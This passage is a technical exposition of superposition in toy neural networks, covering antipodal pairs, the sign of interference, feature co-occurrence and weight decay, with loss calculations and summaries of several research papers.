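A low-loss arrangement is of little use if gradient descent does not find it. Chen and colleagues followed training in models with six features and two dimensions, using only one-sparse inputs. They started many runs near a square and used a large negative bias to switch off the output of some features, so that the runs would pass through several arrangements.

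The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. On each plateau, the weights were close to an arrangement where the gradient is zero. In some runs, a disabled feature became active and the weights ended at a full square. Others went from a square to a pentagon, which lowered the loss from 0.104 to 0.069. Only a minority of the 30 runs with this starting point moved from one plateau to another.

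Going from a square to a pentagon introduces positive interference. Chen and colleagues were not studying the sign of interference, but their results show that a network will represent another feature despite the positive interference this adds, when it can adjust its biases and lengths at the same time.

They never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss. They also sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that favours weights which fit the training data well. In those samples, the hexagon replaced the pentagon at between 600 and 700 training examples, fewer than the 1,000 used in the training runs. So gradient descent can stop at four or five features when storing six would give a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues had similar trouble in two dimensions, where they had to train each model several times and keep the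 best result.

Larger models also change in jumps. Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of every feature in a model that ended up with only antipodal pairs. Features jumped from one dimensionality to another and sometimes swapped places, and the loss dropped at the same moments. The researchers suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps of this kind.

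The starting biases can also affect which features share a neuron. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* trained networks on 512 features, with starting biases that averaged either zero or a negative value. The negative biases produced more monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature. Networks with these biases performed slightly worse than the others at 256, 384 or 512 neurons, and better above 512. The comparison doesn't show whether the remaining overlaps between features were positive or negative.

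Features can overlap even when a layer has room for all of them, so overlap doesn't prove that a network ran out of space. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental polysemanticity", in which neurons respond to several features although the layer has at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can draw two features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep them there. Shi and colleagues don't report a finding about sign, but the gradient of the one-sparse loss suggests that chance overlaps would last in the ReLU output model only if they are negative. Two features that both raise the same neuron and overlap nowhere else have a positive inner product, so training pushes them apart. If one raises the neuron and the other lowers it, their inner product is negative and training doesn't separate them.

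### Summed interference near −1

The adversarially trained toy models in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* kept features whose summed interference was near −1, which fits both antipodal pairs and triangles. The expected sum for random directions is 0, so training seems to have organised the directions in some way.

Half of the training loss came from adversarial inputs. The paper reports results for sparsities from 0.78 to 0.90 because adversarial training consistently made models drop more features in that range. A second experiment multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity, including 0.88 and 0.90, where models with ordinary training dropped none.

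The limit for 20 dimensions is 40 features, well above the 30 in these models, so the models could have represented every feature without positive interference. For example, the features could have formed 15 antipodal pairs, which would occupy 15 dimensions and leave five unused, or ten triangles, which would occupy all 20.

Whenever a set of unit vectors adds up to zero, each vector's inner products with the others add up to −1. Casazza and colleagues call such a set balanced and show that each vector's inner products with the whole set, including itself, add up to zero. The vector's inner product with itself is 1, so the rest must add up to −1. A regular simplex in d dimensions is balanced, and each vector has an inner product of −1/d with each of the d others. A regular pentagon is also balanced, but each vector has an inner product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with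 each of the two more distant vectors. A sum of −1 therefore does not rule out positive interference. The individual inner products would distinguish these arrangements from perpendicular antipodal pairs, where each feature has one inner product of −1 and the rest are 0.

The sums for dropped features are harder to interpret. The paper counts a feature as dropped when its direction is shorter than 0.01, so scaling all directions to length one magnifies vectors that barely affected the network's outputs. The paper's formula also multiplies the weight matrix by its transpose in the order that compares hidden dimensions, although the text describes comparing features. The paper leaves open why adversarial training would favour opposite directions.

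## What negative interference costs when both features are active

A ReLU removes negative interference when the affected feature is absent. When the feature is present, the interference cancels part of its value, so the output is too low.

In an antipodal pair with directions of length one and no biases, the two features share a single hidden number, h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are 0.4 too low. In general, each output is too low by min(x₁, x₂), which reduces the weaker feature's output to 0.

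A better decoder could not recover the lost information, because the inputs (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0) produce the same hidden number. When the two features are equally strong, they cancel completely, and the network returns the same output as it would for an empty input.

The squared error in the example is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, min(x₁, x₂)² averages 1/6, so the pair has an average squared error of 1/3 when both features are active. Returning zero for both would give an average of 2/3. If the features can only be 0 or 1, the pair does no better than returning zeros when both are active, since both outputs are 0 and should be 1.

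### Alternating and simultaneous interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes between alternating and simultaneous interference. Negative interference is harmless in the alternating case, where the network has to identify which of two features, A or B, is present. It is harmful in the simultaneous case, where the network has to output the strength of each feature. The table shows A's readout when each feature is either 0 or 1.

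| Input | Correct output for A | Readout, inner product +½ | Readout, inner product −½ | Readout, inner product −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Only A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The "only B" row shows alternating interference. A ReLU corrects it for both negative inner products, but correcting it for the positive one also takes a negative bias. The "both" row shows simultaneous interference, where the network has to map two different readouts to the same value. With an inner product of −½, a function that jumped from 0 to 1 at a readout of 0.25 would get every row right, but a ReLU has no such jump and returns 0.5 for "both" instead of 1. With an inner product of −1, no function of the readout can get every row right, because "both" and "neither" have the same readout.

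*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that the benefit of storing a feature and the probability of alternating interference are both proportional to p, while the probability of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². Making features rarer therefore shrinks the benefit and the loss from alternating interference together, but shrinks the loss from simultaneous interference faster. The paper concludes that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition. In an antipodal pair without biases, alternating interference adds no loss, so all the loss from interference comes from the simultaneous kind.

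The paper also argues that interference is worse for continuous features than for binary ones, because a large value of one feature can look like a small value of another. This is true of positive interference at an absent feature. But when both features in an antipodal pair are active, interference is worse for binary features, which lose everything, than for uniformly distributed ones, which lose half.

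### Opposite, shared or dropped

Whether an antipodal pair is worth the interference depends on the alternatives. Suppose two equally important features have to share one dimension, and their values are independent and uniform when active. Let q be the probability that both are active and r the probability that exactly one is.

Opposite directions of length one, with no bias, have an error only when both features are active. The expected cost is q/3.

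The features could also share the same direction, with w² = ½. Both outputs are then (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the ReLU has nothing to do because this is never negative. If only one feature is active, with value x, each output is off by x/2, and the total squared error averages 1/6. If both are active, the total is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which averages 1/12. The expected cost is

q/12 + r/6

Without a bias, no other length does better for any q and r. Opposite placement gives less error than sharing when q/3 < q/12 + r/6, which simplifies to q < 2r/3. This means both features must be active in fewer than 40 per cent of the inputs where at least one is. For independent features, q = p² and r = 2p(1 − p), so the condition is p < 4/7, or about 0.57.

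The third option is to store one feature perfectly and drop the other. If the dropped feature's output is always zero, the loss is p/3. Setting its bias to the feature's mean, p/2, reduces the loss to p/3 − p²/4. For independent features, this equals the loss from sharing, so the threshold is 4/7 for both alternatives.

| Activation probability p | Opposite | Shared, or dropped with a bias | Dropped, no bias |
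|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.233 |

When each feature is active with probability p = 0.05, opposite placement adds about a twentieth as much loss as the other placements. It loses its advantage only when features are active more than half the time, which is far more often than in the sparse conditions usually assumed for superposition.

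In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) make the same comparison for any distribution of feature values. They start from a network that stores m features at right angles and place one more feature opposite one of them. If features are rare and independent, storing the extra feature reduces the loss in proportion to p, the probability that a feature is active, while interference when both features are active increases the loss in proportion to p². They conclude that such a network can always reduce its loss by using superposition. In their main experiments, 50 of 10,000 features are active on average, so p is 0.005 and the reduction in loss from adding one feature is about 200 times the increase.

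The threshold depends on the distribution of feature values. For the binary features that Shi and colleagues analyse, placing two features in opposite directions gives an expected loss of 2p², while dropping one gives p, so opposite placement is better when p is below ½. If the model outputs the dropped feature's mean instead of zero, the expected loss from dropping it is p − p², and the threshold falls to ⅓.

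### The phase diagram for two features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension to see which of these arrangements the networks would learn. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The second feature ended up missing, stored opposite the first, or alone in the dimension.

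They also calculated the loss for three fixed weight settings: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Both maps showed abrupt changes between arrangements. In the calculated map, these changes occurred where the loss curves of two settings crossed.

The formulas above show why importance matters. Let the second feature have importance I, with I no greater than 1. An antipodal pair costs (1 + I)p²/6, because each feature has an average error of 1/6 when both are active. Dropping the second feature, with the best bias, costs I(p/3 − p²/4). The pair is cheaper when

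p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

This gives a threshold of 0.57 for equal importance, 0.44 for I = 0.5 and 0.16 for I = 0.1. The threshold falls because storing an unimportant feature brings little benefit, while every co-activation also damages the important feature it is paired with. When the second feature is more important, the roles swap, so the threshold at I = 10 is again 0.16.

A network should therefore pair its less important features first. Elhage and colleagues saw this in models with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. As the features became sparser, superposition began with antipodal pairs of less important features and only gradually reached the most important.

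### An exact solution without biases

In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the exact expected loss for every pair of weights in the two-feature case, for a model without biases. He removed the ReLU from the calculation by integrating only over the inputs that give a positive readout.

McGrath's solution included an arrangement that the original calculation had left out. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both about 1/√2, so the features point in the *same* direction. This is the shared arrangement with w² = ½, which McGrath called the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised it could be a solution when features are uncorrelated.

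McGrath also found that the best weights can differ slightly from the three fixed settings. When the two features are equally important, for instance, giving both directions of an antipodal pair a length slightly above 1 reduces the error when both are active, because the output that remains nonzero is otherwise too low. The benefit is small, raising the threshold for opposite placement from 40 per cent to about 41.

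Some combinations of sparsity and importance had two separate minima, and the switch from opposite to similar weights appeared abrupt. Near such a switch, far fewer starting points could lead to the better minimum than to the worse one, so a trained network may end up with the arrangement that has higher loss.

The confused-feature regime depends on the model having no biases. Suppose two independent features have opposite directions with w² = ½, and each bias equals its feature's mean, p/2. The readouts are (x₁ − x₂)/2 + p/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2 + p/2. Without the ReLU, the total error would be p/3 − p²/4, the same as for McGrath's shared arrangement. The ReLU reduces this error by replacing negative readouts with zero. With trainable biases, opposite directions can therefore match or beat the shared arrangement at every activation probability. Positively correlated features can still do better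 by sharing a direction.

### One partner or several

Directions don't have to be exactly opposite for interference to be negative. If two unit directions have the inner product −c and both features are active, feature j's readout is x_j − c·x_i. Its output is too low by c·x_i, or by x_j if that is smaller, since the output cannot fall below zero. For uniform values, the expected squared error per feature is

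c²/3 − c³/6

When both features are active, the error from negative interference is 0 if their directions are 90 degrees apart, 0.0625 at 120 degrees and 0.167 at 180 degrees. Inputs with one active feature don't favor any obtuse angle over another, but inputs with two active features push the directions back towards a right angle. A network with enough dimensions for all its features would have no overlap between them. If it has too few, it can concentrate negative interference between a few features or spread it across many.

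Three features in a plane are the simplest case. They can form a triangle, or two of them can form an antipodal pair with the third perpendicular to both. Neither arrangement has any error when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues considered only antipodal pairs in their theoretical map for three features and two dimensions, so the comparison here is a direct calculation from the formula, not a published result.

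| Arrangement | Features 1 and 2 active | Features 1 and 3 active | Features 2 and 3 active | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Pair and a perpendicular feature | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

The pair produces about 11 per cent less error than the triangle because a feature cannot lose more than its own value. Without that limit, doubling the inner product from −½ to −1 would quadruple the squared error, and the triangle would have the lower error. With the limit, the squared error is only 2.7 times as large.

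This result depends on the distribution of values. If active features always have the value 1, interference lowers each by exactly c, and the limit has no effect in either arrangement. The triangle then has a loss of 1.5 and the pair a loss of 2. If we also count inputs with all three features active, the triangle has the lower loss whenever p is below ⅓. So concentrating interference in one partner has a small advantage when values vary as they do in the 2022 experiments, but not in general.

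Trained models contain triangles as well as pairs, and Elhage and colleagues describe an equilateral triangle as the optimal strategy for three equally important and sparse features. The calculation doesn't support this for uniform values with unit lengths and no biases, but the difference in expected loss is only about 0.0001 at p = 0.05. Small changes to the triangle's angles also slightly increase the expected loss, so the triangle is a shallow local minimum where gradient descent could easily settle.

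A triangle also preserves information that an antipodal pair loses. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by assigning red, green and blue to three directions 120 degrees apart. As long as at most two colours are present, the hidden vector determines the amount of each. When all three can be present, different mixtures can have the same hidden vector. For example, dark red (⅓, 0, 0) has the same hidden vector as salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔).

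The ReLU output model cannot make full use of this. For the input (0.9, 0.4, 0), the triangle's readouts are 0.7, −0.05 and −0.65, and the outputs are 0.7, 0 and 0. The squared error is 0.20, lower than the antipodal pair's 0.32, but the second feature's output is still 0. A decoder that combined the first two readouts could recover both values exactly. The first value, for instance, is (4 × 0.7 + 2 × (−0.05))/3 = 0.9. The ReLU output model processes each readout separately, so it discards the negative second readout.

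### A network with only simultaneous interference

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study a network in which co-activation is the only source of interference. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, and it has to compute a single number, a weighted sum of the squared feature values. The network's output is

Σ_i‖w_i‖²x_i² + Σ_{i≠j}(w_i·w_j)x_i x_j + b

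The second sum contains the unwanted terms. Each is a product of two feature values and is zero unless both features are active.

The features in this model have a mean of zero, so each unwanted term can be positive or negative whatever the sign of the inner product. The expected loss contains the squared inner product, so opposite directions have no advantage over identical ones. For given lengths, the interference loss depends only on each feature's total squared overlap with the others. A large overlap with one feature therefore gives the same loss as smaller overlaps with several features, if the total squared overlap is the same. The previous calculation favored overlap with a single feature because of the ReLU, which this network lacks.

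Superposition still occurs in this model if the features are sparse enough that their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to have a variance of one, exceeds 3. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and then takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, its kurtosis is 1/p, so p has to be below ⅓. Superposition is worthwhile here even though all interference causes error, because sparse features are rarely active together.

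Scherlis and colleagues also prove that a network that fully uses its dimensions divides its features into mutually perpendicular blocks, so features interfere only within a block. Antipodal pairs are the smallest blocks in which features share dimensions.

### Many active features at once

A network that stores more than 2m features cannot arrange them all in perpendicular pairs, so an active feature may receive both positive and negative interference from many others.

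Guo and colleagues approximate the sum as Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance equal to the product of the number of active features, their mean squared value, and the mean squared overlap between directions. Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 features, 50 are active, and active values are uniform between 0 and 2. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.25, compared with an average active feature value of 1.

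The ReLU and a negative bias together remove more than half of the interference noise at an inactive feature, but noise of either sign causes errors at an active one.

Guo and colleagues find that the loss of a network that stores every feature grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, while the loss from dropped features grows only in proportion to that number. This makes dropping features worthwhile in narrow networks. In their main experiment, all 10,000 features were equally important and equally frequent, yet narrow models dropped some of them, while still storing more features than they had dimensions. Wider models stored every feature. The width at which models began to store them all grew approximately as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features and n is the total number of features.

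The Gaussian approximation ignores exactly how the directions are arranged, and Guo and colleagues say it overestimates how much noise passes through the ReLU. The approximation describes networks with many small overlaps better than those with a few antipodal pairs.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues set an easier task, in which features are binary and the network only has to return positive outputs, of any size, for the active features and zeros for the others. Suppose all directions have length one and no two have an inner product larger than 0.1 in absolute value. With five active features, the lowest possible readout of an active feature is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the highest possible readout of an inactive one is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A bias of −0.55 separates them. With six, an active feature's readout can fall to 0.5 and an inactive one's can reach 0.6, so no single bias is certain to work. If negative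 interference had no effect on active features, their readouts would never fall below 1, and a suitable bias would exist for up to nine active features.

Such worst cases require the interference from every active feature to have the same sign, which is unlikely when the active features are random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that suitable networks with d dimensions can identify nearly all random sets of active features when the expected number of active features is up to the order of d/log n. To guarantee this for every possible set, the number must fall to the order of √d, even when every pair of directions overlaps by the same, smallest possible amount.

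## How co-occurrence decides which features are placed opposite each other

An antipodal pair produces errors only when both of its features are active, so the best partner for a feature is one that rarely appears with it. When features are independent and equally frequent, every partner is equally good. In real data, some features nearly always appear together and others never do. This affects which features are placed opposite each other.

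### Two features that never appear together

A square on a game board can hold a black stone or a white stone, but not both. A network can store these two features, x₁ for black and x₂ for white, in one signed number, h = x₁ − x₂. Because at least one of the two values is always zero, h equals either x₁ or −x₂. ReLU(h) therefore returns exactly x₁, and ReLU(−h) returns exactly x₂.

Opposite placement works for mutually exclusive features however common they are, because they are never active together. Independent features co-occur more often as they become more common, and opposite placement loses its advantage over a shared direction once both are active in 40 per cent of the inputs that contain at least one.

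The ReLU is still necessary. If each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the best linear readout of h explains a fraction 1/(2(1 − p)) of a feature's variance, which is about half when features are rare. The fraction reaches 1 only at p = ½, because exactly one of the two features is then always active and x₁ = (1 + h)/2.

Most pairs of features are sometimes active together and sometimes separately. Let p be the probability that each feature is active, let q be the probability that both are, and let active values be uniform between 0 and 1. Without biases, opposite directions of length one give an expected loss of q/3, and a shared direction with squared length ½ gives p/3 − q/4. The table shows both losses for p = 0.05.

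| How often the features appear together | q | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.0167 |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| Half of the time | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 0.0104 |
| Always | 0.05 | 0.0167 | 0.0042 |

The losses are equal when each feature is active in about 57 per cent of the inputs that contain the other, which is equivalent to the 40 per cent threshold.

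### Larger exclusive sets

If at most one feature can be active at a time, every non-empty input is one-sparse. The one-sparse loss is then exact, and the network can store 2m exclusive features without error. Beyond 2m, positive interference returns, because a single active feature can disturb an inactive neighbour.

The six features in the training runs of Chen and colleagues were mutually exclusive, since each only appeared alone. The paper also shows that regular polygons with five to eight corners remain local minima when there are more features than corners, which helps explain why some runs stopped at a pentagon. Each feature left without a corner adds the same fixed amount to the loss.

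Features that are only ever 0 or 1 are much easier to store. Space n of them evenly around a circle, and choose the length and bias so that an active feature's output is 1 and its nearest neighbours' readouts are exactly 0. This requires

‖w‖² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = 1 − ‖w‖²

All other readouts are negative, so the output is exactly right for any number of features.

| Features in a plane | ‖w‖² | Bias | Output is zero for values below |
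|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | −0.45 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 7.46 | −6.46 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 507 | −506 | 0.998 |

The last column shows why this fails for features of varying strength. With 12 features, the bias that removes the positive interference also removes every feature weaker than 0.87. The weights also become very large.

When only one feature is active, the hidden vector's direction still identifies the feature and its length gives the feature's strength. A decoder that could measure angles would therefore need only two dimensions for any number of mutually exclusive features. The 2m limit applies because the ReLU output model gives each feature only one linear readout followed by a ReLU.

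Mutually exclusive features can also share a direction if the network has other information that distinguishes them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. If the network has already identified the type of text, it can use that to determine which of the two features activated a neuron. This is useful for neurons whose output is never negative, because they cannot represent a signed number such as h.

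### Experiments with correlated and exclusive sets

Elhage and colleagues tested how co-occurrence affects the geometry to learn whether different networks would combine the same features in one neuron. If the combinations were random, one could detect them by comparing networks.

The experiments used two kinds of synthetic data. In a correlated set, the features are either all zero or all active, depending on a single random draw, and each active feature gets its own value between 0 and 1. Fur, ears and eyes might form such a set in an image classifier. In an anticorrelated set, all features are zero with probability S. Otherwise, only one randomly chosen feature is active, with a value between 0 and 1.

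The first models had two dimensions and four features, grouped into two pairs. They placed the features in each pair at right angles when those features were correlated, and opposite each other when they were mutually exclusive.

A short calculation explains both results. Suppose the four directions form a square, with two antipodal pairs, and each set is active with probability a. If the sets are correlated, pairing features within each set gives a loss of 2a/3, because the members are always active together. Pairing features from different sets gives a loss of 2a²/3, which is a twentieth as much at a = 0.05. If the sets are exclusive, pairing features within each set adds no loss, while pairing across sets adds a²/6, or about 0.0004 at the same a. Placing correlated features opposite each other therefore increases the loss far more than placing exclusive features opposite each other reduces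 it.

The same tendency appeared in a larger model, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Within each set the directions were nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks did the same, researchers could treat the features active in one kind of input as if they were not in superposition.

Three correlated pairs make six features, but two dimensions can hold only four without positive overlap. The models placed the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other, so half of the positive overlaps were between features that are always active together. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features do not form a hexagon like this.

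Positive interference between the members of a pair causes no false positives here, because they are always active together. It raises both readouts, but the network can compensate by shortening the directions. With a squared length of ⅔ and no biases, an active pair with values x₁ and x₂ gives the outputs (2x₁ + x₂)/3 and (x₁ + 2x₂)/3. If the values are equal, both outputs are correct and no inactive feature has a positive readout. Otherwise, both outputs are wrong by a third of the difference between the values, and one neighbour from another pair receives positive interference of the same size. The total squared error averages 0.056 for uniformly distributed values.

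The alternative is to merge each pair into a single direction. This stores the pair's principal component, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the combination that varies most, and loses the difference between the two values. The average squared error is 0.083 when one pair is active. This component accounts for seven eighths of the pair's mean squared size, so it is more useful to keep than the difference.

Whether the models merged pairs depended on how often the features were active. All six directions stayed separate up to an activation probability of about 0.05. One pair merged between 0.05 and 0.15, two pairs between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the solution approached principal component analysis (PCA), the method a linear model uses. Pairs also merged in some runs where separate directions would have given a lower loss, which Elhage and colleagues attribute to optimisation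 failure.

"Toy Models of Superposition" summarises its results as an order of preference. The network places correlated features at right angles if there is room and close together if there isn't. If it cannot represent them separately, it merges them into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tend to share dimensions, preferably pointing in opposite directions.

Both parts of this order appear in a model that represents two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions. The features often ended up at the corners of an octahedron, which form three antipodal pairs. Each pair had one feature from each set, so the three features within a set were perpendicular to one another. If each set is active with probability 0.05, this arrangement has a loss of 0.0025. An octahedron in which two of the pairs each contained features from the same set would have a loss of 0.034.

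Training reached the octahedron in different ways across runs. In the run that Elhage and colleagues describe in detail, the network first learned a linear, PCA-like solution, then moved to the better non-linear one in steps visible in the loss. Other runs went directly to an antiprism or to antipodal pairs.

### Features that sometimes appear together

The 2022 experiments cover only the extremes, in which features always or never appear together. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) adds intermediate cases. The researchers trained 1,200 small networks like the ReLU output model, but with separate weights for writing and reading features. They used a setting called a gate to reduce how often two chosen features, A and B, occurred together, then counted how often the two features' directions ended up nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9.

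Without the gate, this happened in 5.4 per cent of runs. As the gate increased in four equal steps, the share rose to 25.4, 31.7, 37.1 and 48.3 per cent. Among runs in which the loss had levelled off, the share rose from 6.8 to 56.2 per cent.

The paper's basic model has 16 features. If every feature had an opposite partner chosen at random, B would be A's partner in 1 case in 15, or 6.7 per cent, close to the result without the gate. The largest increase came at the first step. That would make sense if A's possible partners were otherwise equally good, since even a small reduction in co-occurrence would then make B the best one.

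But Samanta and colleagues point out that the gate also changed how often A and B were active at all, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of co-occurrence. Even at the strongest setting, about half of the runs ended without an opposite pair.

### When interference helps

If two features often appear together, a positive overlap lets one help reconstruct the other. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and use it to challenge the assumption that interference is mainly noise for a network to minimise or filter out.

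The clearest case is a linear model whose inputs all lie in a space of m dimensions, although there are more than m features. The best WᵀW is then a projection that reproduces every input exactly. Feature i contributes ‖w_i‖²x_i to its own readout, so the interference must supply the rest:

interference at i = (1 − ‖w_i‖²)x_i

This interference is positive when the feature is active and zero when it is not. The simplest example is two binary features that always appear together. Both can use the same direction with a squared length of ½, so each feature contributes half of its own readout and its partner contributes the other half.

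Real data fit into m dimensions only approximately. The resulting errors can raise the readouts of absent features or push readouts below zero, and the network can remove these errors with a ReLU and a negative bias.

Prieto and colleagues explain why this was less visible in 2022. In the earlier experiments, the two features in a correlated pair had independent values, so the difference between them accounted for a significant part of the variation. PCA discards that difference, which makes the two features indistinguishable. When many features vary along a few shared directions, PCA discards much less information.

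### Twelve features in a circle

To compare the two mechanisms, Prieto and colleagues generated 12 binary features that behave like months of the year. Each input starts from a random position on a circle, and features near that position are likely to be active. With the default settings in their appendix, about four of the 12 are active on average. Each feature is active in more than a third of inputs, but features on opposite sides of the circle are active together in only about 0.5 per cent.

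The experiment compared networks trained with and without a ReLU at each hidden size m. The linear network always learned the PCA solution, which preserved the circular pattern. For m below 6, the ReLU network learned a similar solution, so neighbouring features had positive overlaps. For m from 6 to 10, it arranged features in antipodal pairs, and the ReLU removed negative interference. At m = 12, every feature had its own dimension.

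The 2m limit probably explains why the change came at m = 6, the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can form perpendicular antipodal pairs and so avoid positive interference entirely. With fewer dimensions, some positive interference is unavoidable, and a circular arrangement puts it between features that often appear together. These features are so common that pairing them at random would add substantial loss, but placing them opposite each other adds almost none if each feature's partner comes from the other side of the circle.

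Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment with features arranged along a figure of eight and over a sphere. The two networks again learned similar overlaps with two or three dimensions and different overlaps with more dimensions.

### Ten thousand words

Their main experiment used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature represented one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and was 1 if the word occurred anywhere in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A ReLU output model had to compress these 10,000 values and reconstruct them. This gives realistic co-occurrence while keeping the true features known.

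At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the 12 months formed a circle, which matches how neighbouring months occur together in the text. None of the months was perpendicular to the others, but a linear decoder explained 98 per cent of their variance.

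The reconstruction of some words depended heavily on context. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only active word, but in real passages the network explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the validation passages that contained it. "Christmas" had an output of only about 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" supplied the rest. A passage that mentioned every month did not produce a false "Christmas", because the contributions of the months nearly cancelled.

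Related words can appear without "Christmas", and their positive interference is then an error. The network used a negative bias with the ReLU to suppress it, but the bias also weakened "Christmas" in unusual contexts. For example, suppose a word contributes 0.7 to its own readout, its usual context contributes 0.5 and the bias is −0.5. The output is 0.7 when the word appears in its usual context, 0.2 when it appears without that context, and 0 when the context appears without the word.

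| Input | Correct output | Output without a bias | Output with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Word in its usual context | 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Usual context without the word | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The bias makes the first two outputs worse and the third correct. If the word appears without the context in 1 per cent of passages and with it in 4 per cent, and the context appears without the word in 20 per cent, the bias reduces the average squared error from about 0.053 to 0.010.

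In an 800-dimensional model, Prieto and colleagues tested whether a linear decoder could explain half of each word's variance. It could for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 required a non-linear decoder. So even on data with strong correlations, most of the words the network represented well depended on the ReLU.

The balance also depended on the amount of text in each example and the number of hidden dimensions. Longer blocks contained more words but had more shared structure, so a linear readout could reproduce more of the network's output. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly perpendicular, while the rarer Roman numerals were still in an ordered arrangement.

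The clusters and circles also appeared in models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words that had occurred so far. The transformer is closer to a language model, though its task was chosen to resemble the original experiment.

### The effect of weight decay

Weight decay is a common training method that penalises large weights. In the word experiment, it restored the semantic clusters at hidden sizes where they had otherwise weakened.

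Prieto and colleagues explain this by comparing the sum of all squared weights, ‖W‖²_F, in the two kinds of solution. The sum is roughly the number of stored features for a network that relies on the ReLU to filter interference, and always m for a projection onto m dimensions. The sums would be about 10,000 and 800 for 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, and 12 and 6 for 12 features in six antipodal pairs. Weight decay therefore favours solutions in which features share directions, especially when there are many more features than dimensions.

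The smaller weights can make reconstruction less accurate. Words that the network reconstructed poorly, with less than 30 per cent of their variance explained, still formed sensible clusters. A network can place a word near related words without storing enough to tell whether that word was present. Shi and colleagues raise a related problem for methods that try to recover features from trained networks. If the goal is a separate direction for every property, merging correlated properties counts as a failure, even when it helped the network's reconstruction.

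The arrangement of features can also have causes other than co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities. No pair of numbers or cities occurred together more often than any other, yet the first network arranged numbers in circles and the second arranged cities as a map. These networks stored quantities they needed for the calculation, such as sines, cosines and coordinates. Two cities can lie in opposite directions because one is in the north and the other in the south, so opposite directions alone are not evidence that two features rarely appear together.

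### Which sign is costly

The results fit together once we take the length of the feature directions into account. Consider two binary features, i and j, without biases, and suppose i is active. Let c be the probability that j is active too, s the squared length of j's direction and g the inner product of the two directions. The expected squared error at j is

c(1 − ReLU(s + g))² + (1 − c)ReLU(g)²

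The first term is the error when j is present and the second is the error when it is absent. The table compares an overlap of +0.5 with one of −0.5.

| Squared length of j's direction | Overlap | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.238 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |

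When features have full length, negative interference never adds more loss than positive interference of the same size, however often the features appear together. It adds none if the features are mutually exclusive, and almost none if they are sparse and independent, in which case c equals the activation probability. Positive interference cannot reduce the loss, because feature j's own contribution already gives the correct output.

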